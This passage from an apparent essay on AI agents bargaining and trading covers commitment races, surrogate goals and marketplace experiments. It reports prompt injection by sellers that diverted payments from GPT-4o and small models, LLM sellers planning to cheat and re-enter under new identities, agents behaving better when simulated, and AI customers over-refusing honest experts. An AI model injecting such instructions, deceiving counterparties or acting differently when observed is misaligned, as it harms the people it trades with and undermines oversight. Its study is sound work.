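9(0.1 + 0.9a) < 5

so a must be just under 0.51. Honest sellers then make 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.51, or about 88 per cent, of their sales instead of 56 per cent.

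A determined maker can change what its books show. In a footnote, Schelling describes a firm that sells a third party the right to royalties on its output in return for a lump sum. A maker with no costs could do a simple version of this by selling a royalty of 8 on every unit. Each sale would then really cost it 8, and an honest auditor would report that cost, but the maker would already have the lump sum. To discover the arrangement, the buyer would have to ask who receives the royalty and what the maker got for it.

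### Answering the sender

Yudkowsky and Mikhail Samin, who has extended the rule to threats in general, hold that one should respond to whoever sent a proxy and disregard the proxy's inability to yield. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a driver and can't change course. If it broke off a cliff by itself, the driver should swerve, since swerving doesn't make more boulders fall. But if somebody pushed it because drivers swerve and lose their place on the road, each driver who swerves encourages the next push.

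Their reasoning comes from logical decision theory, which roughly tells an agent to choose as if its choice also determined what any accurate predictor expects it to do. Refusing a proxy's demand can then influence the sender, who predicted the response before deciding to send the proxy. A reader's reply to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) points out that refusing an unfair offer punishes the earlier decision to be unfair, even if the person who made that decision has since become something that can't decide anything.

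Most trade doesn't require such an unusual theory. If makers send new agents every month and can see how buyers responded to the last ones, giving in this month leads to more unfair demands next month through ordinary cause and effect. The theory matters mainly when the two sides will meet only once and the maker can predict the buyer's response.

The position suggests testing whether this counterparty would exist, with these demands, if nobody gave in to its kind. A landlord who warns that he will evict a tenant for not paying rent passes, because he would rather have a tenant who pays, whether or not the warning works. A blackmailer who would have to spend money to publish a photograph, and would gain nothing by publishing it, fails. The seller with a cost of 8 would refuse an offer of 7 even if buyers never gave way, but the maker would not have installed its limit in that case.

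Taken literally, the test is too strict. If no buyer ever paid 9, the honest seller would accept 8.50, so the last part of its price fails the test too. The test is more useful for working out how much gain there is to share. The buyer ignores any limit that would disappear if nobody gave in to it, uses the remaining costs to calculate the gain, and asks whether the price divides that gain fairly. The honest seller still has a cost of 8 and a fair price of 9, while the maker has a cost of 0 and a fair price of 5.

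The test can also catch limits that nobody set to exploit anyone. Suppose a software supplier offers sales agents with different minimum prices, and valve distributors copy whichever agent earns the most. Agents with high minimums will spread because buyers give in to them. An inquiry into the owner's purpose, like the one English courts make before piercing a company's veil, would find nothing wrong, because each distributor only picked a successful product. But the limits would disappear if buyers stopped giving in, so they fail the test.

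### Who commits first

The buyer's refusal is also a commitment. If sellers never lowered their prices in response, the buyer would accept a price of 9, which leaves it a gain of 1. The maker can therefore apply the same test to the buyer's rule and decide to ignore it. The buyer can answer that it asks for only half the gain, while the maker asks for nine-tenths. This is a good answer, but it relies on a standard of fairness and no longer on who installed each commitment.

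Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how badly this symmetry could turn out. He considers agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not how the situation arose. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment, even if it hasn't had time to think properly.

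Two such agents might fight even if both wanted to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The two often agree, but they differ if, for example, a buyer values a good at 10 and has only 4 to spend, and the good costs the seller nothing. The Nash price is then 4, which gives gains of 4 and 6 and a product of 24, the largest possible within the buyer's budget. The Kalai–Smorodinsky price is 2.86, which gives each side about 71 per cent of its maximum gain. A seller committed to the Nash price and a buyer committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky price would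 never trade.

People seldom ruin each other this way, and Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might be worse. They could make drastic commitments by altering their own code, and others would find those commitments easier to believe. A powerful system might also have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He is not certain the problem is serious. For ordinary sellers who want repeat business, reputation probably still matters a good deal.

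Yudkowsky's rule would reduce the damage. The buyer who thinks 2.86 is fair could accept a price of 4 with probability just under 2.86/4, so about 71 per cent of sales would go through. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a different remedy for two sides who must claim shares of a pie before seeing each other's claim. Each side commits to punish an excessive claim in proportion to the excess. If both claim 51 per cent, each ends up with 47 per cent rather than nothing.

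The article's author was at first fairly confident in this answer but within days found a possibly fatal flaw. A player might make an exception and give in to anyone who committed without knowing about it. This seems harmless, because those people couldn't have been counting on the exception. But if everyone reasons this way, those who commit without finding out about the other side win, and the race to commit begins again.

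Samin replies that someone who commits because they expect some people to give in is making a threat, even if they never thought about this particular target. The test is therefore based on what would happen if nobody gave in to the counterparty's kind. Only those who would have committed anyway pass, and refusing them would not have deterred them.

Economic models are less alarming when backing down is costly but possible. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models two bargainers who can commit because conceding is costly. Bargainers who know each other well agree at once. As concessions become extremely expensive, the model predicts a single result, the Kalai solution, which keeps the two sides' gains in a fixed ratio. The model also has equilibria in which agreement takes time. An owner who can change an agent's limit, but only with some trouble,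 is closer to Dutta's case than to Kokotajlo's.

### What source code shows about purpose

A buyer might hope that examining the seller's program will show whether it was made to extract concessions. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when one player can run a copy of another to see what it will do. In the paper's main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. An honest AI would earn $50,000 for her and the company to share, but the company could instruct it to steal everything. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to test a copy first.

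If Alice can't test the AI, she expects theft and keeps her money in the bank. In one equilibrium where she can, she tests it five times in six and the company cheats 7 per cent of the time. She then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation can help both sides whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation.

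Bargaining is different because the seller may want the buyer to see its limit. In another of their games, the player who might simulate gets 2 and the other gets 1 if simulation is impossible. Free simulation creates a second equilibrium in which the other player takes a tougher position, knowing that the first will see it and adapt. This reverses the payoffs, so the simulator does worse even though it chose to simulate. Likewise, a buyer who reads a selling agent's code helps the maker if it finds the limit of 9 and pays, because the maker needed the buyer to see that commitment.

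This result assumes that the simulator always does what is best for it given what it has found. A buyer who keeps to the 5/9 rule doesn't do this, so it can look at the code without giving the maker this advantage, but it still won't learn why the limit is there.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that decide how to act by running one another. Such programs treat two others alike if they behave alike. Cooper and colleagues consider this an advantage, because programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves fail to cooperate when their code differs trivially. But it makes simulation useless for judging what a program was made to do. The honest distributor's agent and the maker's agent may contain the same line of code, which rejects any price below 9, and they will behave identically in every test. Proving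 things about a program instead of running it is no better, and may be impossible for a large neural network.

Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side could also supply fake code or swap the program later, as with a registered agent. A capable agent might notice that it is in a simulation and behave better there.

The reasons for a limit are more likely to appear in the seller's invoices, or in what the owner knew when setting it. One useful sign is whether the limit depends on the seller's costs or on what the buyer would pay. If an agent's minimum for the same good is 9 for a buyer who would pay 10 and 18 for one who would pay 20, a cost of 8 doesn't explain the difference. Buyers who compared prices could notice this, though they would have to allow for honest reasons such as credit risk or the size of the order. The maker could set a limit of 9 for everybody, but would lose every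 customer who values the good at less than 9.

Makers have a strong motive to hide their purpose. If a buyer knows that a maker installed the limit, the 5/9 rule leaves the maker with just under 5 on average. If the buyer takes the limit for a genuine cost and pays, the maker gets 9. Hiding the purpose is therefore worth slightly more than 4 a sale, but it is awkward to keep up, because the maker must convince buyers that the limit cannot move while hiding that somebody chose it.

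The disguise also works less well as more makers use it. The reader who replied to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that if most immovable counterparties turn out to be fronts for unfair makers, people will suspect all of them and refuse their terms. That would discourage makers, but it would also hurt sellers whose costs really are 8.

### Installed preferences that do no harm

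An agent isn't necessarily hostile to a buyer just because somebody gave it a strange preference to change how others treat it. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) describes a kind of preference that would not be evidence of hostility. Suppose Alice fears that someone will threaten to kill her unless she pays. She makes herself care about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across as strongly as she cares about staying alive. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

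Baumann calls this a surrogate goal. He thinks people could hardly change their own preferences in this way, but designers might be able to give AI systems such goals from the start. The designer would install the goal specifically to influence other people's behaviour, as the maker did with its limit of 9. But the limit makes a buyer who agrees to it pay 4 more than the fair price, whereas a well-designed surrogate goal leaves Bob's chance of getting paid the same. So one has to ask both whether someone installed a preference to influence others and whether it leaves them worse off.

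Baumann wants the goal to be neutral towards people who make threats because, if it made threats less profitable, they might punish anyone who adopted it by harming what that person originally cared about. Neutrality is hard to achieve, since platinum could become scarce or mining could become cheaper. Bob must also believe that Alice cares about spheres. Once she does care about them, she would rather keep it quiet, because publicity invites threats, so Baumann suggests that she announce the change before making it.

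The surrogate goal also might not last. An agent that truly dreads the sphere has a reason to protect itself by adopting another surrogate goal, or to delete the dread. Baumann suggests making the agent care about keeping its new preferences. A comment on his article proposes choosing an event that sometimes happens naturally and is easy to prevent, so that the agent has a reason to keep caring about it even when nobody makes threats.

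In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can behave as if they had such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted the model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it normally gives in to the first.

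The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour. The third method used three separate conversations. In the first, the model decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat. In the next, it rewrote any such threat as the corresponding ordinary threat. In the last, it answered the rewritten message without knowing about the surrogate goal. The fourth method was the same as the third, except that the researchers had fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

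Fine-tuning matched the normal responses best, the three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9 per cent. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 per cent when the models could reason before answering and by more than 10 per cent when they couldn't.

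In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions to prevent this before they could test anything else. They suspect that pointless threats were rare in the training data, so the models responded as if there must be some reason to take them seriously. Anyone could have extracted concessions from such an agent with almost no effort.

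The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The experiments tested only how the target responds when it can either give in or refuse. Nobody has tested whether people or agents who make threats would notice a surrogate goal, believe the target really has it, and threaten that goal instead.

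## Setting terms: price, deposit, limit or refusal

The pump manufacturer will rarely know for certain whether a seller is honest or who owns it, but it still has to decide what terms to offer. It could start with a $300 trial order from one of the fifty sellers, for 15 valves at $20 each. The 30 per cent deposit would be $90.

### When a risky trade still pays

Suppose the manufacturer gains $10 if the seller delivers, compared with buying from its usual supplier, and loses its $90 deposit if the seller disappears. If p is the chance of fraud, the trade pays on average when

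10(1 − p) > 90p, or p < 10%

The seller could put up a forfeitable deposit of its own, or bond, of $40, which goes to the buyer if the valves don't arrive. Fraud then costs the buyer only $50, and the trade pays when

10(1 − p) > 50p, or p < 1/6 ≈ 17%

For a gain G, a loss L and a bond B, the break-even chance of fraud is G / (G + L − B). A $40 bond compensates the buyer but doesn't deter a fraudster, who still comes out $50 ahead. To deter fraud, the bond would have to be more than $90.

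The buyer could ask for a lower price instead. An $8 discount on the final payment raises the break-even chance as much as the $40 bond does, since 18 / (18 + 90) is also 1/6. But a fraudster will readily agree to the discount, because it never expects to collect the final payment. An honest seller loses the full $8, whereas locking up $40 for six weeks at 10 per cent annual interest costs it less than 50 cents. If honest sellers make only $6 on the order, they will refuse the discount, and only fraudsters will accept.

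Refusing is therefore better than asking for a lower price when the discount needed to cover the risk is more than an honest seller could afford. At a 30 per cent chance of fraud, the buyer would need about $29 off a $300 order, and should be more suspicious of a seller who agreed to it. It would do better to refuse or to pay after inspection, which puts less money at risk.

### Which findings change which term

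A break-even chance doesn't limit the total loss. Suppose the manufacturer allows each seller $100 of credit, enough for one trial order. If one dishonest maker built all fifty sellers, the manufacturer could lose $5,000. A limit of $100 per maker caps that loss at $100, however many names the maker uses.

If the forty are honest distributors that use the same sales software, the manufacturer should apply the limit to each distributor separately. If it can't tell whether they are honest or all run by one fraudster, it can set one limit for the whole group. With that limit, it misses 39 trial orders, worth $390, if the distributors are honest, but avoids losing another 39 deposits, worth $3,510, if one fraudster runs all forty.

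Other findings affect other terms:

| Finding | Term it changes | Effect on the trial order |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer could recover 80% of a loss from the owner or an insurer | Deposit the buyer will pay | The loss falls to $18, and the break-even chance rises to 36% |
| Several sellers have one owner | Credit limit | $100 covers all of them together |
| The maker's record suggests a 30% chance of default | Bond, or refusal | The seller must put up at least $67 |
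| The owner set a minimum price to extract concessions | Price | The buyer refuses some of the time; a bond doesn't help, because the valves will arrive |
| No evidence either way | Size and timing of payment | The buyer pays after inspection |

A buyer that reduces all these findings to one trust score may apply the wrong remedy.

### Limiting the action itself

Agents often provide no evidence of their origin. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for the heads of public services and established businesses, recommends limiting what an unidentified agent can do, with a spending cap, a fresh "are you sure?" prompt to the person the agent acts for, a receipt, and a way to undo the action.

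When an agent identifies itself, Loosemore proposes three checks on each consequential request. The service first checks the operator's digital signature, then checks that the person's permission is still valid and covers this exact action. Finally, it applies its own limits, whatever the permission allows, because a hijacked agent may carry a genuine signature. If any check fails, the service refuses politely and gives a reason.

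The rule for the first check is "No signature, no entry", but Loosemore also warns that many agents will use the customer's own browser or app and look like the customer. A strict signature rule may encourage more owners to have their agents do this. The limits on the action have to protect the service from these agents, so it makes sense to apply them to everyone, including people.

The pump manufacturer can set similar limits on its buying agent. The agent might pay an unfamiliar seller up to $100 without approval, ask a manager before paying any larger deposit, and keep a signed copy of each offer. To be able to recover its money, the manufacturer could pay by card or have the deposit held in escrow until inspection. Escrow makes honest sellers wait for money they may have wanted for buying brass. Cryptocurrency payments are much harder to undo because, as Hadfield and colleagues point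 out, cryptocurrency has no built-in way to reverse a transaction.

Checks take time and money, so how much a buyer checks should depend on how much it could lose. Suppose 5 per cent of sellers are frauds and a check catches four in five of them. The check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $90 = $3.60 on the trial order, but $480 on a $12,000 deposit. If it costs $20, it is worth buying only for the deposit. Hadfield and colleagues propose three levels of checking: a counterparty could ignore identity, confirm only that the agent has a registered ID, or also ask for parts of its profile, such as its principal or the scope of its authority. They compare this with the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

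*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes capping transaction value and requiring oversight for agents with little reputation until they earn more freedom. An owner can also give its buying agent standing rules. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum estimated gain, limiting the markup over a benchmark price, or demanding more evidence before accepting.

### How today's agents choose among strangers

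None of the main marketplace experiments of 2025 and 2026 tested whether a trading agent changes its terms when told who made its counterparty and for what purpose. The closest experiments tested false claims, stronger and weaker models, or the effect of a bond.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents searched for businesses, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for orders. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Some businesses added false claims to their descriptions, including a Michelin listing, 50,000 satisfied customers and food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others inserted text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent.

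Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of this, but the false instructions often led OpenAI's older GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the manipulator. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models. The test also doesn't show whether the resistant agents could recognise a false credential or just ignored credentials, because they had no signed ones to check. An agent that ignores every credential is hard to fool but would gain nothing from Harlow Brass's genuine one.

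A second weakness, which affected every model, was that agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, although it was 4.5 times in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. Customers' total benefit also fell when agents received a hundred search results instead of three, by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

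This habit would reward an owner who sells under many names. If all fifty valve sellers reply equally fast, someone who owns forty of them has an 80 per cent chance of making the first offer. The manufacturer can remove this advantage by having its agent wait until a deadline and then compare all the offers.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then haggled without further human involvement. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and the run that counted produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

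For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as others rated theirs, and 11 of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other preferred the Haiku result. A buyer could therefore benefit from knowing which model a seller uses, even if the seller is honest. But the agents all represented colleagues who would meet to exchange the goods, so they had little reason to vet each other.

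Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested bonds in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. Their sellers and buyers, all GPT-4o, traded goods whose quality the buyer learned only after paying. An honest seller of a good product made $4, while one that passed off a poor product as good made $6. One market had only seller ratings. In the other, sellers could also put up an $8 bond, which they lost if a buyer paid $1 to challenge the product and proved that the seller had misrepresented it.

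The bond made cheating less profitable than honesty once buyers challenged more than a quarter of false products. At exactly a quarter, the expected profit from cheating was 6 − 0.25 × 8 = 4, the same as from honesty. With bonds available, sales of misdescribed goods fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, although total sales rose from 357 to 462. Buyers' total benefit nearly doubled, and sellers also earned more.

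The result is encouraging but comes from five runs per market and one old model. Bonds also made little difference when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war: there were 8.0 false sales with bonds and 9.8 with ratings alone. Sellers in those runs could message one another, and cheating was much rarer than in the first comparison even without bonds, so the bonds had less to prevent.

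### Honest newcomers turned away

An agent can be too suspicious as well as too trusting. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) studied markets for expert services, where the seller diagnoses a problem and chooses between a cheap treatment and an expensive one. In one version, customers could verify which treatment they had received but had no guarantee that it would solve the problem. No AI customer approached an AI expert, even one that charged the same markup on both treatments and so had no financial reason to choose the wrong one. The customers would have done better buying from those experts.

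They had reason to be suspicious, because most of the other AI experts cheated when nothing stopped them. Their mistake was to refuse the honest experts too, even though prices set those experts apart. In the valve market, refusing a seller with a 5 per cent chance of fraud costs the buyer 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $90 = $5 on average.

This error is hard to notice because the buyer never sees what a refused seller would have done. The buyer can check by placing trial orders with a random sample of the sellers it would normally reject. If one in five really is a fraud, it loses $10 per trial on average, or $200 over twenty trials. If nearly all deliver, the buyer has good reason to relax its rule, though twenty orders are too few to distinguish a 5 per cent fraud rate from a 10 per cent one with much confidence. Reserving a small part of regular purchases for such orders also lets newcomers build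 a record without paying heavy dues.

### Favouring some models over others

An agent that learns which model its counterparty uses may trust that counterparty more or less as a result. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models on questions with one right answer, showing each model the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. When the peers were unlabelled, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time. Labelling the peers as a different model family reduced this to 6.9 per cent. Labelling them as the model's own family raised it to 16.4 per cent, but that increase was not statistically significant.

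The models were responding to the label when they resisted a wrong answer, so their resistance doesn't show good judgment. Telling them that they belonged to Group Blue and their peers to Group Green cut the rate even further, to 4.2 per cent. A buying agent with this bias might discount a correct warning about a seller because another company's model sent it.

Labels can also disrupt cooperation. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which groups of 9 to 25 agents had to agree on a leader or on which members to remove. Agents gained nothing by favouring their own kind, but when they could see each other's model family, they split into factions along those lines. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the real models, and colours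 had a similar effect. Labelled groups reached a decision 81 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for unlabelled groups, and used 55 per cent more text on average.

The direction of such a bias is hard to predict. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of models decided how much of a 10-point allowance to put into a shared pot each round. Some were told only that they were playing another AI agent, and others were told, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both sides were instructed to pursue the common good, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less if told it was playing itself. When both were instructed to be selfish, it contributed 3.0 points more. These differences shrank to 0.5 and 0.1 points after the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the rules. Because the effect is so sensitive to wording, it is a poor basis for predicting how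 agents will trade.

A buyer can test its own agent by swapping the model names on otherwise identical offers and checking whether its choices change. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the names from the agents but keeping them in the software that coordinates the group, which needs them to trace faults. Similarly, the valve buyer could show the agent that compares offers only the price, delivery date and specification, and have a simple program use information about the sellers' owners to enforce the credit limits. Asking the agent to reason before answering should also help, since this removed most of the effect of labels in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues.

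### When checks become a toll

Suppose every buyer insists on a credential that costs $500 a year. An established distributor with 10,000 orders a year pays 5 cents an order, while a new one with 20 pays $25 an order, which is more than it makes on each. The established firms would have little reason to want a cheaper check, and one of them might own the company that issues the credentials.

*Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a market in which buyers' agents spend tiny sums to unlock verified facts about a product, such as a used car's history. The risks it lists include barriers that entrench established firms, but it leaves these for others to solve.

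A credential check has probably become a mere fee for market access if its price stays well above the cost of performing it, or if it excludes small sellers who default no more often than those who pass. The best remedy is for buyers to accept whatever form of protection the seller can provide. A new distributor without the credential could post a bond, get insurance, or accept payment after inspection. Buyers could also waive the credential for orders below a fixed amount. When sellers have several ways to qualify, no single issuer can charge much more than its check is worth.

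### Good records built to be spent

Some makers will pass every check because they plan to cheat only once, when it is most profitable. When Lei and colleagues ran a market without bonds, questioning before each round suggested that every seller intended to exploit the end of the game, and 63 per cent intended to return under a new identity. They also cite research on eBay, where negative feedback about sellers rose by 44 per cent before those sellers left.

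Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, show that a better reputation can make this problem worse. A good record attracts more business, which raises both the future profit from honesty and the amount a cheat can take today. Let f be the honest fee on each dollar that customers entrust to the agent, θ the share of that dollar it could steal, and β the discount factor. When reputations change slowly, a better record makes cheating more tempting if

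θ > f / (1 − β)

In one numerical example, an agent can earn 6 cents in fees on each dollar or steal 70 cents. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fees from staying honest are worth 6 / 0.1 = 60 cents, less than the theft, so the most trusted agents face the greatest temptation. With a factor of 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20, and a good record is a reason to stay honest. An owner who plans to close an agent next month has a very low discount factor, however good the agent's ratings are.

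Gatta and colleagues also study stakes that grow with the seller's business. If locking up a dollar costs the seller 2 cents a round and the discount factor is 0.9, a stake of more than 12.5 cents on each dollar entrusted reverses the result.

A long run of small, easy successes followed by a request for much more trust is the warning sign. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Buyers should give most weight to past orders of a similar size, and raise a seller's limit more slowly than its record grows. If the limit were a tenth of the value already delivered, a fraudster would have to supply $120,000 worth of valves before it could take a $12,000 deposit. The pump manufacturer needs its valves in six weeks, so it has no time to build up such a limit and would do better to put the deposits in escrow.
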